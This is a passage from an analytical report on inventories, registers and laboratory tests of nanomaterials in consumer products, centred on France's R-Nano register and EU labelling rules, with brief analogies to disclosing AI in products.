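The curators do not seem to have published a separate reply to the critique, but they responded to it through the overhaul and Kuiken's remarks about misuse. The Virginia Tech team accepted that a list based on marketing claims was open to criticism, but described the critique as chiefly about missing dose data, which outside researchers could now upload. Most of the critique was about whether the products existed and whether the list was current. The new archive checks and evidence ratings did more to address those complaints, and Berube and colleagues had recommended that a university team take over the upkeep. They had also proposed writing to each company to confirm its entry. The team still worked mainly from websites, although reporters had found the 2006 mistakes by phoning the companies.

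### The European lists

The Danish Consumer Council, the Danish Ecological Council and the Technical University of Denmark opened the Nanodatabase in 2012. They asked the public to look in shops for packaging with the word "Nano" on it (Bergeson 2012, *Danish Consumer Council and Danish Ecological Council Launch Nano Database*). Like the American curators, they relied on manufacturers' claims. They had also started by going through existing lists, including the Wilson Center's, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks that both inventories found silver to be the most common named material and agreed on the number of unnamed materials.

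In 2015 the Danish list, which covered only products available to Europeans, had about 400 more products than the American list, which covered products worldwide. Hansen and colleagues attributed the difference partly to rapid growth in Europe that year and partly to more frequent updating of the Danish list. The second explanation is another reason to distrust product counts as a measure of any market.

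The main difference was that the Danes also rated exposure and hazard. Each product received five coloured dots, three for the potential exposure of workers, consumers and the environment and two for the hazard to people and to the environment. Red meant high, yellow medium, green low and grey unknown. If a company disclosed titanium dioxide, its product got a red dot for human hazard because of the material's acute toxicity, whereas a product described only as "nanotechnology" typically got a grey one. Hansen and colleagues stressed that a red dot did not mean the product was dangerous to use, but companies would surely still prefer a grey dot for marketing reasons.

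The American curators refused to rate products because they wanted manufacturers to take part. Steffi Friedrichs, head of the Nanotechnology Industries Association, told Physics Today that inventories based on product claims tended to turn into "lists of shame". She had an obvious interest in saying so, and the 16 lost claims in Denmark don't suggest a mass withdrawal. Still, a curator who depends on sellers' openness risks discouraging it by giving open sellers poor ratings.

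| List | Kept by | Size | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Products Inventory | Wilson Center, later with Virginia Tech | 1,814 in 2015 | Online, but in August 2026 its summary still gave the October 2013 total |
| Nanodatabase | Two Danish campaign groups and the Technical University of Denmark | 1,212 in 2012, over 5,000 by 2023 | Weekly updates reported in 2025; uncertain for 2026 |
| Nanosilver list | The European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC | 141 in 2012 | No updates since 2013 |
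| Nanoproduktdatenbank | BUND, a German environmental group | Over 200 at its launch | Unclear by 2015 |

The Nanodatabase is thus the only one of the four with evidence of regular updates in recent years. *Toward Product Safety and Circularity* described these updates as weekly. Bergeson & Campbell, an American law firm, noted that the database had passed 4,000 products, but also that its curators could not identify the material in about 75 per cent of the products with nanomaterials suspended in liquid.

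### False claims about AI

The same two errors would affect a catalogue of AI products compiled from advertising, and there is already good evidence that some companies make false claims about their use of AI, which American enforcers call "AI washing". In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for misleading statements about their use of AI. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to make its AI better at picking investments, but it did not have that capability.

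In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors by claiming that the app used AI to complete purchases without human help. The indictment alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. An inventory based on Nate's publicity would have listed the app as an AI product, and shoppers using it had no easy way to check.

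These cases prove that some sellers exaggerate their use of AI while AI attracts money, but they do not show how many do, because enforcers choose which sellers to pursue. Sellers may also make the opposite error and stop mentioning AI once the word becomes a liability. The evidence for that comes from nanotechnology, and even there it is thin.

IOGEAR's response to its fine suggests how the two errors could be linked. The easiest way for a company to stop making a false claim about AI is to stop mentioning AI. That is the right result if the product contains no AI, but if the company has only exaggerated what its AI can do, buyers also lose the true information that the product contains AI. Hansen and colleagues recommended both compulsory disclosure of nanomaterials in consumer products and a ban on marketing products as "nano" when they contain none. For AI, American enforcers have so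 far applied the second recommendation, which poses little risk to a company that says nothing about the AI in its product.

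## The French mandatory register, 2013 to 2026

Since January 2013, France has required companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year to report it to the environment ministry. Product inventories, by contrast, could list only what sellers advertised, and officials in Britain and the United States relied on voluntary reports from companies.

The duty to report nanomaterials came out of the Grenelle de l'environnement, a national consultation on environmental policy that ran from September to December 2007. The consultation produced a commitment to anticipate the risks of exposure to nanomaterials, according to *Study to Assess the Impact of Possible Legislation to Increase Transparency* (Camboni, Bowman and colleagues, 2014), a review of register schemes for the European Commission. Parliament wrote the duty into the Environment Code in July 2010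 through the Grenelle II Act. It wanted the authorities to know which nanomaterials were in use, in what quantities and for what, and to be able to trace them from the manufacturer or importer to the last professional user. The information was also meant to serve risk assessment and the public. A decree of February 2012 set out who must report, and a ministerial order that August listed what. ANSES, the national agency for food, environmental and occupational health and safety, built the R-Nano website and manages the data.

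### One declaration, from importer to builders' merchant

A French importer that buys two tonnes of nanoscale titanium dioxide from a German chemicals company and sells it to a paint manufacturer has to declare the powder. French law treats goods from elsewhere in the European Union as imports, and the threshold is 100 grams per substance per year. The law largely follows the EU's 2011 definition of a nanomaterial, but covers only substances intentionally made at the nanoscale. They must be loose, mixed into something without being bound to it, or part of a material that is meant to release them. The law therefore covers titanium dioxide in liquid paint but not carbon nanotubes locked into the frame of a tennis racket, although whoever brought the loose nanotubes into France would have had to declare them.

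The importer opens an account on the R-Nano website and files one declaration for each substance.

| Part of the form | What the importer enters | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name, address, line of business, role in the supply chain | No |
| Chemical name | "Titanium dioxide", in English | Yes, unless the company successfully claims secrecy |
| Other details of the substance | Formula, registry number, particle size, clumping, shape, coating, surface area and charge | No |
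| Quantity | Kilograms produced, imported or distributed | Only as ranges and national totals |
| Uses | Codes for the economic sector, type of product and process | Yes, unless the company successfully claims secrecy |
| Customers | Names and addresses of professional customers | No |

Few importers could fill in the particle data themselves. The form asks for the average diameter with its standard deviation, the measuring method (electron microscopy, for example) and a graph of the size distribution. The German company is more likely to have this information. That company is not bound by French law, but may enter the technical data on R-Nano and give the importer a declaration number. When the importer types in the number, the site attaches the data to the importer's declaration and shows the importer only the chemical name.

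The importer also receives a number for its own declaration and must pass that number to the paint manufacturer. The manufacturer does the same for the merchants. The chain ends when a merchant sells a tin to a household, because only sales to professionals must be declared.

AI products need something similar. A toy manufacturer that buys a chatbot model could cite the developer's filing by number. A regulator could then connect the manufacturer to the filing, and the developer would not have to show the manufacturer how it trained the model.

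Declarations are due before 1 May and cover the previous calendar year. Each company waits for its supplier's declaration number, so one late supplier delays every company further down the supply chain. ANSES extended the 2022 deadline to 31 May (*France Asks Providers to Give Updated R-Nano Declaration Numbers to Customers*, National Law Review, 2022). The ministry allowed the same extra month in 2024 and 2025, mainly for distributors at the end of the chain.

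Most of the declaration form is confidential by default. A company can also request secrecy for the chemical name and uses if publishing them would harm a trade secret or its rights in research results. In 2013 the authorities accepted every request, but companies made them in only 112 of 3,409 declarations, presumably because the default rules already protected the information they cared about.

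A company that breaks the rules risks a fine and daily penalty payments. Inspectors check some declarations on site. DREAL Normandie's *Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées* (2025) describes a visit by the regional environmental inspectorate to a Toyo Ink pigment plant near Rouen. The visit covered the accuracy of the plant's R-Nano declaration because inspectors had asked the company for evidence about it a year earlier. They proposed no further action on that point, but their findings are confidential, so outsiders cannot learn whether the declaration was accurate.

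### What the first declarations revealed

By 1 July 2013, 933 companies and other bodies had started 3,941 declarations and completed 3,409. They reported 504,104 tonnes, 282,014 of them produced in France and the rest imported. Carbon black accounted for 274,837 tonnes and silica for 155,072, together 85 per cent of the total. Both materials hardly appeared in the Danish product inventory, but the French authorities found them in the first year by asking every supplier for a weight in kilograms.

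The register also covered quantities too small to require registration under REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, which sets a threshold of one tonne a year per company. Camboni and colleagues estimated that 50 to 60 per cent of the substances in the first French declarations fell below that threshold.

The substances were hard to count because companies enter the chemical name in a free-text box, where some had written "carbon black" and others "noir de carbone". Only 59 per cent of the declarations that ANSES analysed gave a CAS number, the standard identifier for a chemical. The agency could say only that France had between 243 and 422 different substances at the nanoscale.

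### The 2020 assessment

ANSES published its first full review in December 2020, covering 52,000 declarations from 2013 to 2017. In them, companies reported producing or importing more than 400,000 tonnes of nanomaterials a year. But according to ANSES's *Nanomaterials* (2020), a summary of the review, 90 per cent of the data on characteristics such as particle size, surface area and surface charge were unusable. Only 10 per cent of the declarations gave correct information on use.

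ANSES manages the register and uses it in risk assessments, so it has an interest in collecting more data. But these figures reflect badly on its own scheme, which makes them easier to believe.

The gaps matter because a nanomaterial's toxicity depends on the size and surface of its particles as well as on the chemical. Officials can learn from an entry that reads "titanium dioxide, two tonnes" that the powder is in France, but without usable particle data a toxicologist has little basis for assessing its toxicity.

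ANSES blamed the register's poor data on the authorities' early leniency, which was meant to help companies get used to the system. Companies could enter "information unavailable" for the particle data and "not applicable" for the uses. Declaration numbers probably made the problem worse. The ministry acknowledges in its annual report on the register, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l'état nanoparticulaire* (2026), that when a supplier's data are invalid, every customer who cites its number imports the same invalid data.

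The agency proposed to end the exemptions, demand more complete answers and set up a system to verify entries. It also wanted the reporting duty to cover exports and extend further down the supply chain towards consumers. It suggested lowering the threshold of 50 per cent nanoscale particles, and asking companies how many workers might be exposed and what quantity went to each use. It asked the government to reconsider the secrecy rules and let more public health bodies use the data.

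The government adopted the simplest of these proposals. From January 2022 the form no longer offered "not applicable" for uses, and companies at the start of a supply chain could no longer answer "information unavailable" in certain fields. In January 2026 the ministry still thought it needed several more years of declarations to judge the effect of these changes. The duty to declare has not expanded towards consumers, and the threshold is still 50 per cent.

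In its *Note d’appui scientifique et technique*, published in February 2026, ANSES examined 10,097 declarations from 2022, the first year of the new form. Some 27 per cent had no figure for surface area, and about another quarter had implausible ones, which made ANSES question the sincerity of the declarations. Roughly half therefore had a believable value. That may be better than in 2020, but the two results are not comparable, because the 2020 result covered all the particle data and not just surface area. ANSES reports that the site has required an answer in the surface area field since 2024, but adds that this ensures a complete form without ensuring a sincere answer.

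### Fewer declarations, the same tonnage

The same ANSES note sets out how reporting has changed since 2022. Each year's declarations describe activity in the year before.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations submitted | 10,714 | 9,839 | 8,585 |
| French companies and bodies declaring | 1,175 | 1,094 | 1,096 |
| Tonnes produced in France | 232,428 | 206,910 | 182,804 |
| Tonnes imported | 69,918 | 98,534 | 117,152 |
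| Total tonnes | 302,347 | 305,443 | 299,956 |

In two years, declarations fell by 20 per cent and total tonnage by less than 1 per cent. Within that total, French production fell by 21 per cent while imports rose by 68 per cent.

ANSES argued, partly from the steady tonnage, that 2022 was still a representative year. That is reasonable for the bulk materials, but the total is a poor guide to small declarants. A few producers of carbon black and silica account for most of the weight, so the total would barely change if hundreds of distributors of minor pigments stopped declaring.

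The market may have shrunk or consolidated, or the stricter form may have put some companies off. Some may also have concluded from a new EU definition, published in June 2022, that their materials no longer counted. The published totals do not show how much each of these contributed to the fall. The number of open accounts would be a poor guide to participation. It rose to 3,574 in 2024, but the Ministère de la Transition écologique suspects that many of them are dormant, according to the previous year's edition of its report, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2025).

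### The dispute over the 2022 definition

R-Nano still uses a definition derived from the European Commission's 2011 recommendation. The Commission replaced that recommendation in 2022 to reflect scientific progress and to establish a single definition across EU laws, which had used slightly different ones. ANSES argued in 2023 that the new text was more restrictive and less flexible, and that it could weaken public health protection.

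Both versions keep the basic test of counting particles by number, but they differ in the details:

- The 2011 text allowed lawmakers to lower the threshold of 50 per cent to as little as 1 per cent for reasons of health, safety, the environment or competitiveness. The 2022 text fixes it at 50.
- The 2022 text covers only "solid" particles and excludes "single molecules".
- Where particles have clumped or fused together, the 2022 text counts the individual particles only if they are "identifiable".
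- The 2022 text excludes materials with a surface area below 6 square metres per cubic centimetre. The 2011 text had no such exclusion, and it allowed a material to qualify as nano if its surface area was above 60.

The surface limits follow from geometry. A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface area of 6/*d* per unit of volume, which is 60 square metres per cubic centimetre for spheres 100 nanometres across and 6 for spheres 1,000 nanometres across. A powder below the new limit of 6 therefore has less surface area for its volume than smooth spheres 1,000 nanometres across.

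The government asked ANSES how adopting the new definition in France would affect R-Nano. The agency sorted the 2022 declarations, which companies had filed before the Commission published the definition, so it could not have influenced what they declared.

ANSES first identified the types of substance that the text excludes, such as liposomes (tiny bubbles of fat that carry drugs or cosmetic ingredients). Companies report surface area per gram, so ANSES then multiplied each figure by the substance's density to get the surface area per cubic centimetre. For example, a powder with 2 square metres per gram and a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre has 8 square metres per cubic centimetre. ANSES ruled out anything below 6. It treated anything from 6 to 10 as doubtful, because measurements of identical samples can differ by up to 10 per cent and the density is often uncertain too.

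ANSES next checked whether the particles were solid. It accepted metals, clays and carbon materials automatically. It accepted other substances if the company had described them as a solid or powder, or had measured their surface area with a gas-adsorption method that works only on solids. It classed polymers as doubtful, because a company might argue that each particle is a single molecule. Staff examined the rest one by one.

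| Under the 2022 definition | Declarations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration would clearly remain | 9,062 | 90% |
| The data are too poor to tell | 926 | 9% |
| It might disappear, depending on how the company reads the text | 106 | 1% |
| It would almost certainly disappear | 3 | Less than 0.1% |

By weight, 97 per cent would clearly remain in the register. Most of the 926 unclear cases were pigments in liquid mixtures. If pigments are assumed to be solid, which ANSES thought realistic, the share of declarations that would clearly remain rises to almost 98 per cent. On these figures, the Commission's change looks nearly harmless to the register.

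ANSES gave two reasons for not stopping there. The first is that the declarations at risk concern newer and more complex materials, such as liposomes and polymers, and the law set up the register partly to trace such materials as they reach the market. Carbon black will be declared under any definition, but its use in tyres was already known without the register.

Each company decides for itself whether its material meets the definition, and if it decides that it doesn't, it files nothing, so no official sees the decision. A vague term therefore gives a company that would rather not declare a defensible reason to stop. Some companies already dispute whether particles made of fats are solid. ANSES asked who has to be able to identify "identifiable" particles, and by what means. The individual particles in silica are fused into clusters and hard to tell apart, so producers could claim that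 silica is no longer a nanomaterial. Silica made up 31 per cent of the tonnage in the register's first year.

ANSES could not account for this possibility when it sorted the substances, because checking would require a microscope image of each one. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on silica producers not interpreting the text in their own favour. ANSES has no evidence that they would, and the Commission could remove much of the doubt with clear guidance. The agency asks for a glossary and support for companies if France adopts the text. A duty to disclose AI would have the same weakness if each manufacturer could decide privately that its software was not "AI".

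The new definition might also bring in substances that companies do not have to declare today, and ANSES found no satisfactory way to identify them.

### What officials and researchers have used it for

Only bodies named in a 2012 decree can request data from the register. They include the medicines agency, the public health agency and two research institutes for occupational and industrial safety. By early 2025 they had made just over 28 requests in twelve years. The ministry's reports describe studies of workers' exposure, notably to titanium dioxide in construction, epidemiology, and research on controlling industrial risks.

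The clearest case of a discovery through the register comes from farming. From 2013, many companies declared uses in plant protection products, such as pesticides, which led ANSES to examine those entries in detail. This resulted in a laboratory study that looked for nanoparticles in pesticides and biocides, which ANSES assessed in its June 2025 *Opinion on the analysis of the results of an exploratory study*. In 2022, about a third of declarations came from companies that gave their business as wholesale trade in grain, seeds and animal feed. The share is approximate because some companies seem to enter their customers' line of business instead of their own. A web search for products advertised as "nano" would probably not have led to grain merchants.

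Research on the health of workers who handle nanomaterials has gone badly. In 2014 France's public health agency started EpiNano, a long-term study to look for effects on the lungs and heart among workers at sites that produced or used titanium dioxide, silica, carbon black or carbon nanotubes. After ten years it had enrolled 26 establishments and 630 workers, and Santé publique France's *Report on the EpiNano National Program* announced that the agency was ending the study in its existing form. Companies had to declare their nanomaterials to the state, but the agency had no legal means to oblige them to take part in the study. The agency gave this as a reason for ending the study, along with the logistics and the complexity of the data.

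The law also lets the authorities require a company to provide information on the toxicity of its substance and on people's exposure to it, which ANSES must collect. As of January 2026, the authorities had never used this power, so the mandatory French register had received no toxicity studies by this route, while the voluntary American programme had received very few.

### The products it cannot identify

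Neither a shopper nor an official can use R-Nano to find out whether a particular sunscreen contains nanomaterials. The last company in the supply chain to declare is the one that sells to a shop or another professional, and it may cover several products in one declaration if they contain the same substance. Any trade names that companies give are confidential. The public gets an annual report and tables of chemical names, uses and tonnage ranges, which can show that companies use a certain substance in cosmetics but not which cosmetics contain it.

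ANSES concluded in *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances* (2025) that the register largely achieved its aim of tracing substances, but gave only a partial picture of their uses, the sites that handle them and the exposure of workers and nearby residents. Some declarations come from a head office that never handles the material. ANSES recommended a separate declaration for each site, including the number of workers concerned, and a searchable public database. It also repeated its call to extend the duty to declare to finished products and waste.

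According to ANSES's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du 13 mars 2025* (2025), the agency's expert committee discussed finished products because they may account for much of the general public's exposure to nanomaterials. The committee adopted the conclusions unanimously. But ANSES had not yet consulted the companies that would have to file the extra declarations, and the cost to companies was the main argument against such schemes elsewhere in Europe.

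### Belgium, Denmark and Sweden

Other countries drew the boundaries differently, as a comparison based largely on Camboni and colleagues' account of the Belgian and Danish rules shows.

| Register | What companies report | Main exemptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Substances, whether loose, in mixtures or in materials meant to release them | Sales to the public; simplified forms for research | Annual since 2013 |
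| Belgium | Substances and mixtures for professional users | Cosmetics, biocides, medicines, food, animal feed, pigments | Substances since 2016, mixtures since 2017 |
| Denmark | Mixtures and articles for sale to the public that can release nanomaterials | Food, cosmetics, medicines, pesticides, many uses of pigments, carbon black and silica in rubber | First reports due in June 2015 |
| Sweden | Nanomaterials in chemical products, within an existing register | Finished articles such as clothing | Still under study in 2014, in place by 2025 |

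Belgium copied France's 100-gram threshold and declaration number, but it requires companies to notify a substance before they put it on the market. A French declaration can arrive up to sixteen months after the sale. Belgium postponed a decision on finished articles until it had evaluated the register. It also exempts cosmetics and pigments, two of the larger groups in R-Nano, so its register lacks much of what made the French data interesting.

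The Danish register comes closest to what a consumer might want. Companies must report the product's name, how much of it they sell, what people use it for and which nanomaterial it contains. Particle size and surface area are optional in Denmark but mandatory in France. However, access to the Danish register is largely limited to officials, so the product names don't reach shoppers.

Denmark also left out most paint pigments, as well as the carbon black and silica in rubber. These are old materials used in very large quantities, and the biggest of them were already subject to REACH. Without them, officials could concentrate on newer materials whose risks are less certain, but the register gives no overall picture of nanomaterials in Danish products. France included such materials, and its register has thousands of declarations for familiar powders.

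Sweden added nanomaterials to its existing register of chemical products, as Norway had done. Norway's requirement is light. Companies tick a box if a hazardous chemical product contains nanomaterials and mark the ingredient in the list they already submit. This approach covers paints and cleaning products but not socks or tennis rackets. In its 2025 opinion, ANSES named all three countries, along with Norway, among the few in Europe that had a register.

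### How much difference compulsion made

Mandatory reporting clearly brought in more companies. In six months, 933 companies and other bodies reported to the French register, compared with 29 submitters to the American programme and 13 submissions to the British scheme. The French figure includes some foreign suppliers, as well as distributors, whom the American programme did not pursue in the same way. But 670 of the declarants were based in France, which has a much smaller economy than the United States, so no plausible adjustment closes the gap. Camboni and colleagues noted that voluntary schemes had not achieved satisfactory participation in any country that tried them.

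The French authorities obtained national tonnages, annual records and the links between suppliers and customers, which no voluntary scheme had provided. They could do this because the law required companies to report weights and names, which companies have in their accounts. Compulsion worked much less well for measurements. Many companies did not have the data or gave figures that could not be right, and for years they could state on the form that the information was unavailable.

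It is also unknown how many companies fail to comply with the law. Camboni and colleagues warned in 2014 that many might not have heard of it, especially distributors of mixtures. The EPA compiled a separate list of nanomaterials on sale and used it to estimate that companies had left about two-thirds of the commercial chemicals unreported. But when ANSES looked for substances missing from R-Nano in 2026, its only suitable data on nanomaterials in France came from R-Nano.

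## Laboratory tests of products that should say "nano"

Anyone who can pay a laboratory can check an ingredient list without the manufacturer's help. French consumer groups and inspectors bought sweets, soups, sunscreens and make-up, tested them for nanoparticles and compared the results with the packaging. They found nanomaterials in most of the products they chose, but very few of the packages mentioned them.

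### Where EU law requires the word

Article 19 of the EU's 2009 cosmetics regulation requires manufacturers to write "nano" in brackets after the name of any ingredient in nanomaterial form, so a sunscreen might list "Titanium dioxide [nano]". This requirement took effect on 11 July 2013. Cosmetics & Toiletries' *Use and Labeling of Nanomaterials in the EU* mentions a concern that people would mistake the word for a warning. A similar rule for biocides followed in September 2013, and one for food on 13 December 2014, as the legal news service JD Supra reported. The three rules do not share a definition of "nanomaterial".

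| Products | What counts as a nanomaterial | Minimum share of particles under 100 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | An insoluble or biopersistent material, intentionally manufactured, with a dimension or internal structure of 1 to 100 nanometres | None |
| Food | An intentionally produced material of nanoscale size | None |
| Biocides | Much the same as in the Commission's 2011 definition | 50 per cent |

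Read literally, the rules for cosmetics and food make an ingredient "nano" if even a tiny fraction of its particles are small enough. The DGCCRF, the French authority for consumer protection and fraud control, therefore disregards shares of up to 10 per cent, to allow for measurement error and stray particles from the environment. According to Detcheverry and Nouvellon (2022), in *Searching for [nanos] in everyday products*, a report for the French campaign group AVICENN, the Commission and the other member states have tolerated a threshold of 50 per cent in cosmetics, which does not appear in the regulation.

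Colourants, preservatives and ultraviolet filters in cosmetics need authorisation in nano form as well as a correct label. Carbon black is the only colourant with that authorisation. Titanium dioxide may be nano in a sunscreen, where it blocks ultraviolet light, but not in a lipstick, where it is a pigment. A lipstick manufacturer that discovers nanoscale titanium dioxide in its pigment therefore can't make the product legal by adding "[nano]" to the package. The label would disclose an illegal ingredient, so the company has a strong reason to say nothing or to argue that its pigment is not a nanomaterial.

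### The cosmetics portal

Cosmetics companies must also notify the Commission of nanomaterials through an online portal before they sell a product. The Commission was supposed to publish a catalogue based on these notifications by 11 January 2014, but published it on 15 June 2017. ECOS's *Nanomaterials in cosmetics published after three year delay* (2017) describes the inaccurate notifications behind the delay. Some companies had notified ingredients that clearly were not nanomaterials, including water, and others had left out ingredients that were.

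The 2018 update of the European Commission's *Catalogue of nanomaterials in cosmetic products placed on the market* lists 27 nanomaterials and the types of product that contain them. It does not name brands, and the Commission takes no responsibility for the content of the notifications. It lists titanium dioxide under its colourant name in lipsticks and eye shadows. Readers cannot tell from the catalogue whether companies were openly notifying a use that the regulation does not permit or had picked the wrong name on the form.

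According to a Nanotechnology Industries Association (2021) summary of a Commission report, about ten of the roughly 800 new cosmetics notified each day are declared to contain nanomaterials, a little over 1 per cent. The DGCCRF found nanomaterials in 87 per cent of the cosmetics in one survey. Much of the gap must come from the inspectors' choice of products, but companies that apply the 50 per cent threshold also have fewer nanomaterials to notify.

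The Commission recently tried to drop the notification duty. In June 2026, negotiators from the Parliament and the Council restored it, though companies will no longer have to notify six months before sale, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals*. EU ministers approved the regulation in November (The Brussels Times, *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*, 2026).

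### Counting particles

AVICENN sent its products to the LNE, France's national metrology laboratory. Its staff used a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across a sample and forms an image from the electrons the surface gives off. The beam also makes atoms emit X-rays whose energy depends on the element, so the staff could tell silver from titanium. They then measured the particles in the images and calculated the percentage smaller than 100 nanometres. In a Labello lip balm, 63 per cent of the iron oxide particles were below that size.

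The measured percentage of nanoscale particles has a margin of error. If technicians measure *n* particles and a share *p* of them are nanoscale, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 300 particles and a share of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin is about 6 percentage points either way. A result of 47 per cent would therefore be too close to the legal threshold of 50 per cent to show whether a biocide is above it, while a result of 25 per cent would clearly be below it. The formula assumes that the technicians pick particles at random, which is hard when large particles cover small ones.

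Laboratories can also disagree about what counts as a single particle. Suppose a powder consists of 30-nanometre grains stuck together in clumps 300 nanometres across. A technician who measures the grains under an electron microscope reports 100 per cent nanoparticles. Dynamic light scattering, a cheaper method, measures the clumps and finds none. Laser diffraction, another common method, cannot detect particles under 100 nanometres. Detcheverry and Nouvellon found that suppliers had issued "non-nano" certificates based on such tests, so a brand could break the rules while holding documents showing compliance.

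The LNE found that most of the silver particles it detected in a Signal children's toothbrush, and perhaps all of them, were nanoscale. Unilever, which owns the brand, had another laboratory test the raw ingredient, silver phosphate, and that laboratory concluded it was not a nanomaterial. Both results may be right, since one laboratory examined the powder and the other the finished brush. Unilever did not answer AVICENN's questions about the methods its laboratory used and the particle sizes that laboratory measured. The LNE had not measured enough particles to determine a full size distribution.

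### Twenty products from UFC-Que Choisir, 23 from AVICENN

The French consumer organisation UFC-Que Choisir tested seven foods, nine cosmetics and four medicines. Its *Nanoparticules dissimulées* (2018) reports that all 16 foods and cosmetics, which are subject to the labelling rules, contained nanoparticles, but that only three packages mentioned them. In six products, the ingredient in question was entirely nanoscale. The organisation filed complaints against nine manufacturers.

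Michail (2018) reports in *Four manufacturers face Paris High Court legal complaint over undeclared nanoparticles* that all the silica in a Ducros spice mix, a Maxwell House instant cappuccino and a Casino dried soup was nanoscale. In peanut M&M's, 34 per cent of the titanium dioxide was nanoscale, well above the DGCCRF's cut-off but below 50 per cent.

AVICENN published its results in December 2022, and an English version followed in January 2023. The LNE found nanoparticles in 20 of the 23 products. AVICENN wanted to find undisclosed nanomaterials, so it had chosen products that it suspected of containing them but that did not carry the word "nano". It could afford only about twenty tests, and the report states that the sample is not representative.

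Not all of the twenty products with nanoparticles broke the labelling rules, which do not cover the drug, the dog food, the paint or the absorbent pad from under some chicken. All six foods (AVICENN counted the dog food as one) contained nanoscale silica, and five of them, including an infant formula, did not list silica as an ingredient. That can be legal, because under a 2017 French order, silica that makes up less than 1 per cent of a food's weight can count as a processing aid, which the manufacturer need not list. Manufacturers may also leave out additives that came in with another ingredient, which is how Aoste explained the silica in its ham. The word "nano" goes after an ingredient's name, so it does not appear when silica is left off the list.

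All six cosmetics contained nanoscale titanium dioxide as a colourant, a use the regulation does not allow. One of them, the Labello balm, carried a "natural" certification that was supposed to rule out such particles.

### Inspections by the DGCCRF

The DGCCRF has checked cosmetics for nanomaterials since 2017, and the results are spread across several sources. The economy ministry released the first figures in January 2018, and the trade news site CosmeticOBS covered the 2019 checks. *Cosmetics and nanos* (2021), by the compliance consultancy EcoMundo, describes the 2020 sampling. *Mieux contrôler et encadrer l'usage des nanoparticules* (2023), the government's reply to a written question by the deputy Karl Olive, gives the 2021 figures. CosmeticOBS's *DGCCRF inspections for 2024–2025* (2026) reports on a talk that a DGCCRF official gave in April 2026.

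| Checks | What inspectors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Published January 2018 | 40 cosmetics; 74 foods such as sweets, cake decorations and spices | Nanoparticles in 87 per cent of the cosmetics and 39 per cent of the foods; one product declared all of them |
| 2019 | Nearly 70 companies; 30 products or ingredients | Nine products with unauthorised nanomaterials, which companies withdrew; three unlabelled sunscreens |
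| 2020 | 11 cosmetic ingredients, 27 finished products | 82 per cent of the ingredients were nanomaterials declared as "non-nano" |
| 2021 | 13 sun products, 11 other cosmetics | Six complied |
| 2021 | Four textiles | Two with undeclared nanosilver; one without the nanosilver it advertised |
| 2024 | 31 companies that make, sell or use carbon black | Irregularities at 23 per cent |

These percentages are easy to misread. The "82% of non-compliances" in EcoMundo's headline refers to nine of 11 ingredient samples. The result is still troubling, because a cosmetics company that trusts its supplier's description will leave the word "nano" off its labels in good faith.

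The industry did not necessarily improve between 2018 and 2024, because the 87 per cent and 23 per cent figures measure different things. The 2018 figure is the share of products that contained nanoparticles, while the 2024 figure is the share of companies with at least one failing, including failures to notify the portal. Inspectors issued six compliance orders and one warning. The 2024 survey was limited to the one legal nano colourant, so a company using an unauthorised pigment would have been outside its main subject.

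The 2021 sunscreens mostly failed on particle size rather than labelling. Eleven of the 13 contained nano titanium dioxide, which is legal as a UV filter, but its particles were smaller than the rules permit. The government reported missing labels on only one of the other two. A sunscreen could therefore be correctly labelled "[nano]" and still break the law.

### Why these are not market shares

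UFC-Que Choisir looked for five substances known for nanoscale particles, and the DGCCRF tested the kinds of food that tend to contain them. The 16 out of 16 and the 87 per cent therefore measure how often suspicion was justified among these products. If 500 of a supermarket's 10,000 products contained an additive that is usually nanoscale, a tester who bought only from those 500 would find nanoparticles almost every time, although the true share in the shop would be 5 per cent. Nobody seems to have tested a random sample of all products on sale.

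The tests are better evidence on a narrower point, the share of products with nanoparticles that declare them. The 2018 government percentages imply that about 64 products contained nanoparticles, and one of them declared everything the inspectors found. In UFC-Que Choisir's sample, the figure was three out of 16. AVICENN's sample doesn't help here because it excluded labelled products. The way products were selected could still distort the other two figures, and some of the 63 other products in the government tests may have been legally exempt. But when so few products with nanoparticles are labelled, a shopper learns almost nothing from the absence of "nano" on a package.

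Publication also led to changes that the labelling law alone had not. Companies withdrew two textiles after the DGCCRF's visit. Aoste promised AVICENN that it would remove nanoscale additives from its products, and the underwear brand Nana announced a range without silver particles. Both companies made these commitments just after being caught, and AVICENN did not report retesting their products.

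The groups could have chosen their samples more efficiently if officials had helped. AVICENN asked the environment ministry which companies had declared nanomaterials to R-Nano, but the ministry refused to say, citing commercial confidentiality. The DGCCRF would not give AVICENN the list of products that inspectors had already tested, even those without nanoparticles.

Inspectors of AI products would have less physical evidence to test. A laboratory can count titanium dioxide particles in a cream, but a toy that sends a child's questions to a model on a remote server contains nothing comparable to count. Monitoring the toy's network traffic might reveal the connection but not which model answered. Inspectors would have to rely more on the developer's documents, and the "non-nano" certificates are a reason to be wary of those.

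### What the companies replied

McCormick, which owns Ducros, told Michail that its silica did not contain "intentionally produced nanomaterials" as EU law defines them, and that the company used nothing with the functional properties of nanoparticles. Avène also rejected the accusation of concealment, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Nanoparticules dissimulées*. Many cosmetics companies argue that "intentionally" in the cosmetics regulation refers to size, so an ingredient is exempt if nobody set out to make it nanoscale. French officials reject this because the word describes the manufacturing. The officials' reading is better, and silica for food is plainly manufactured.

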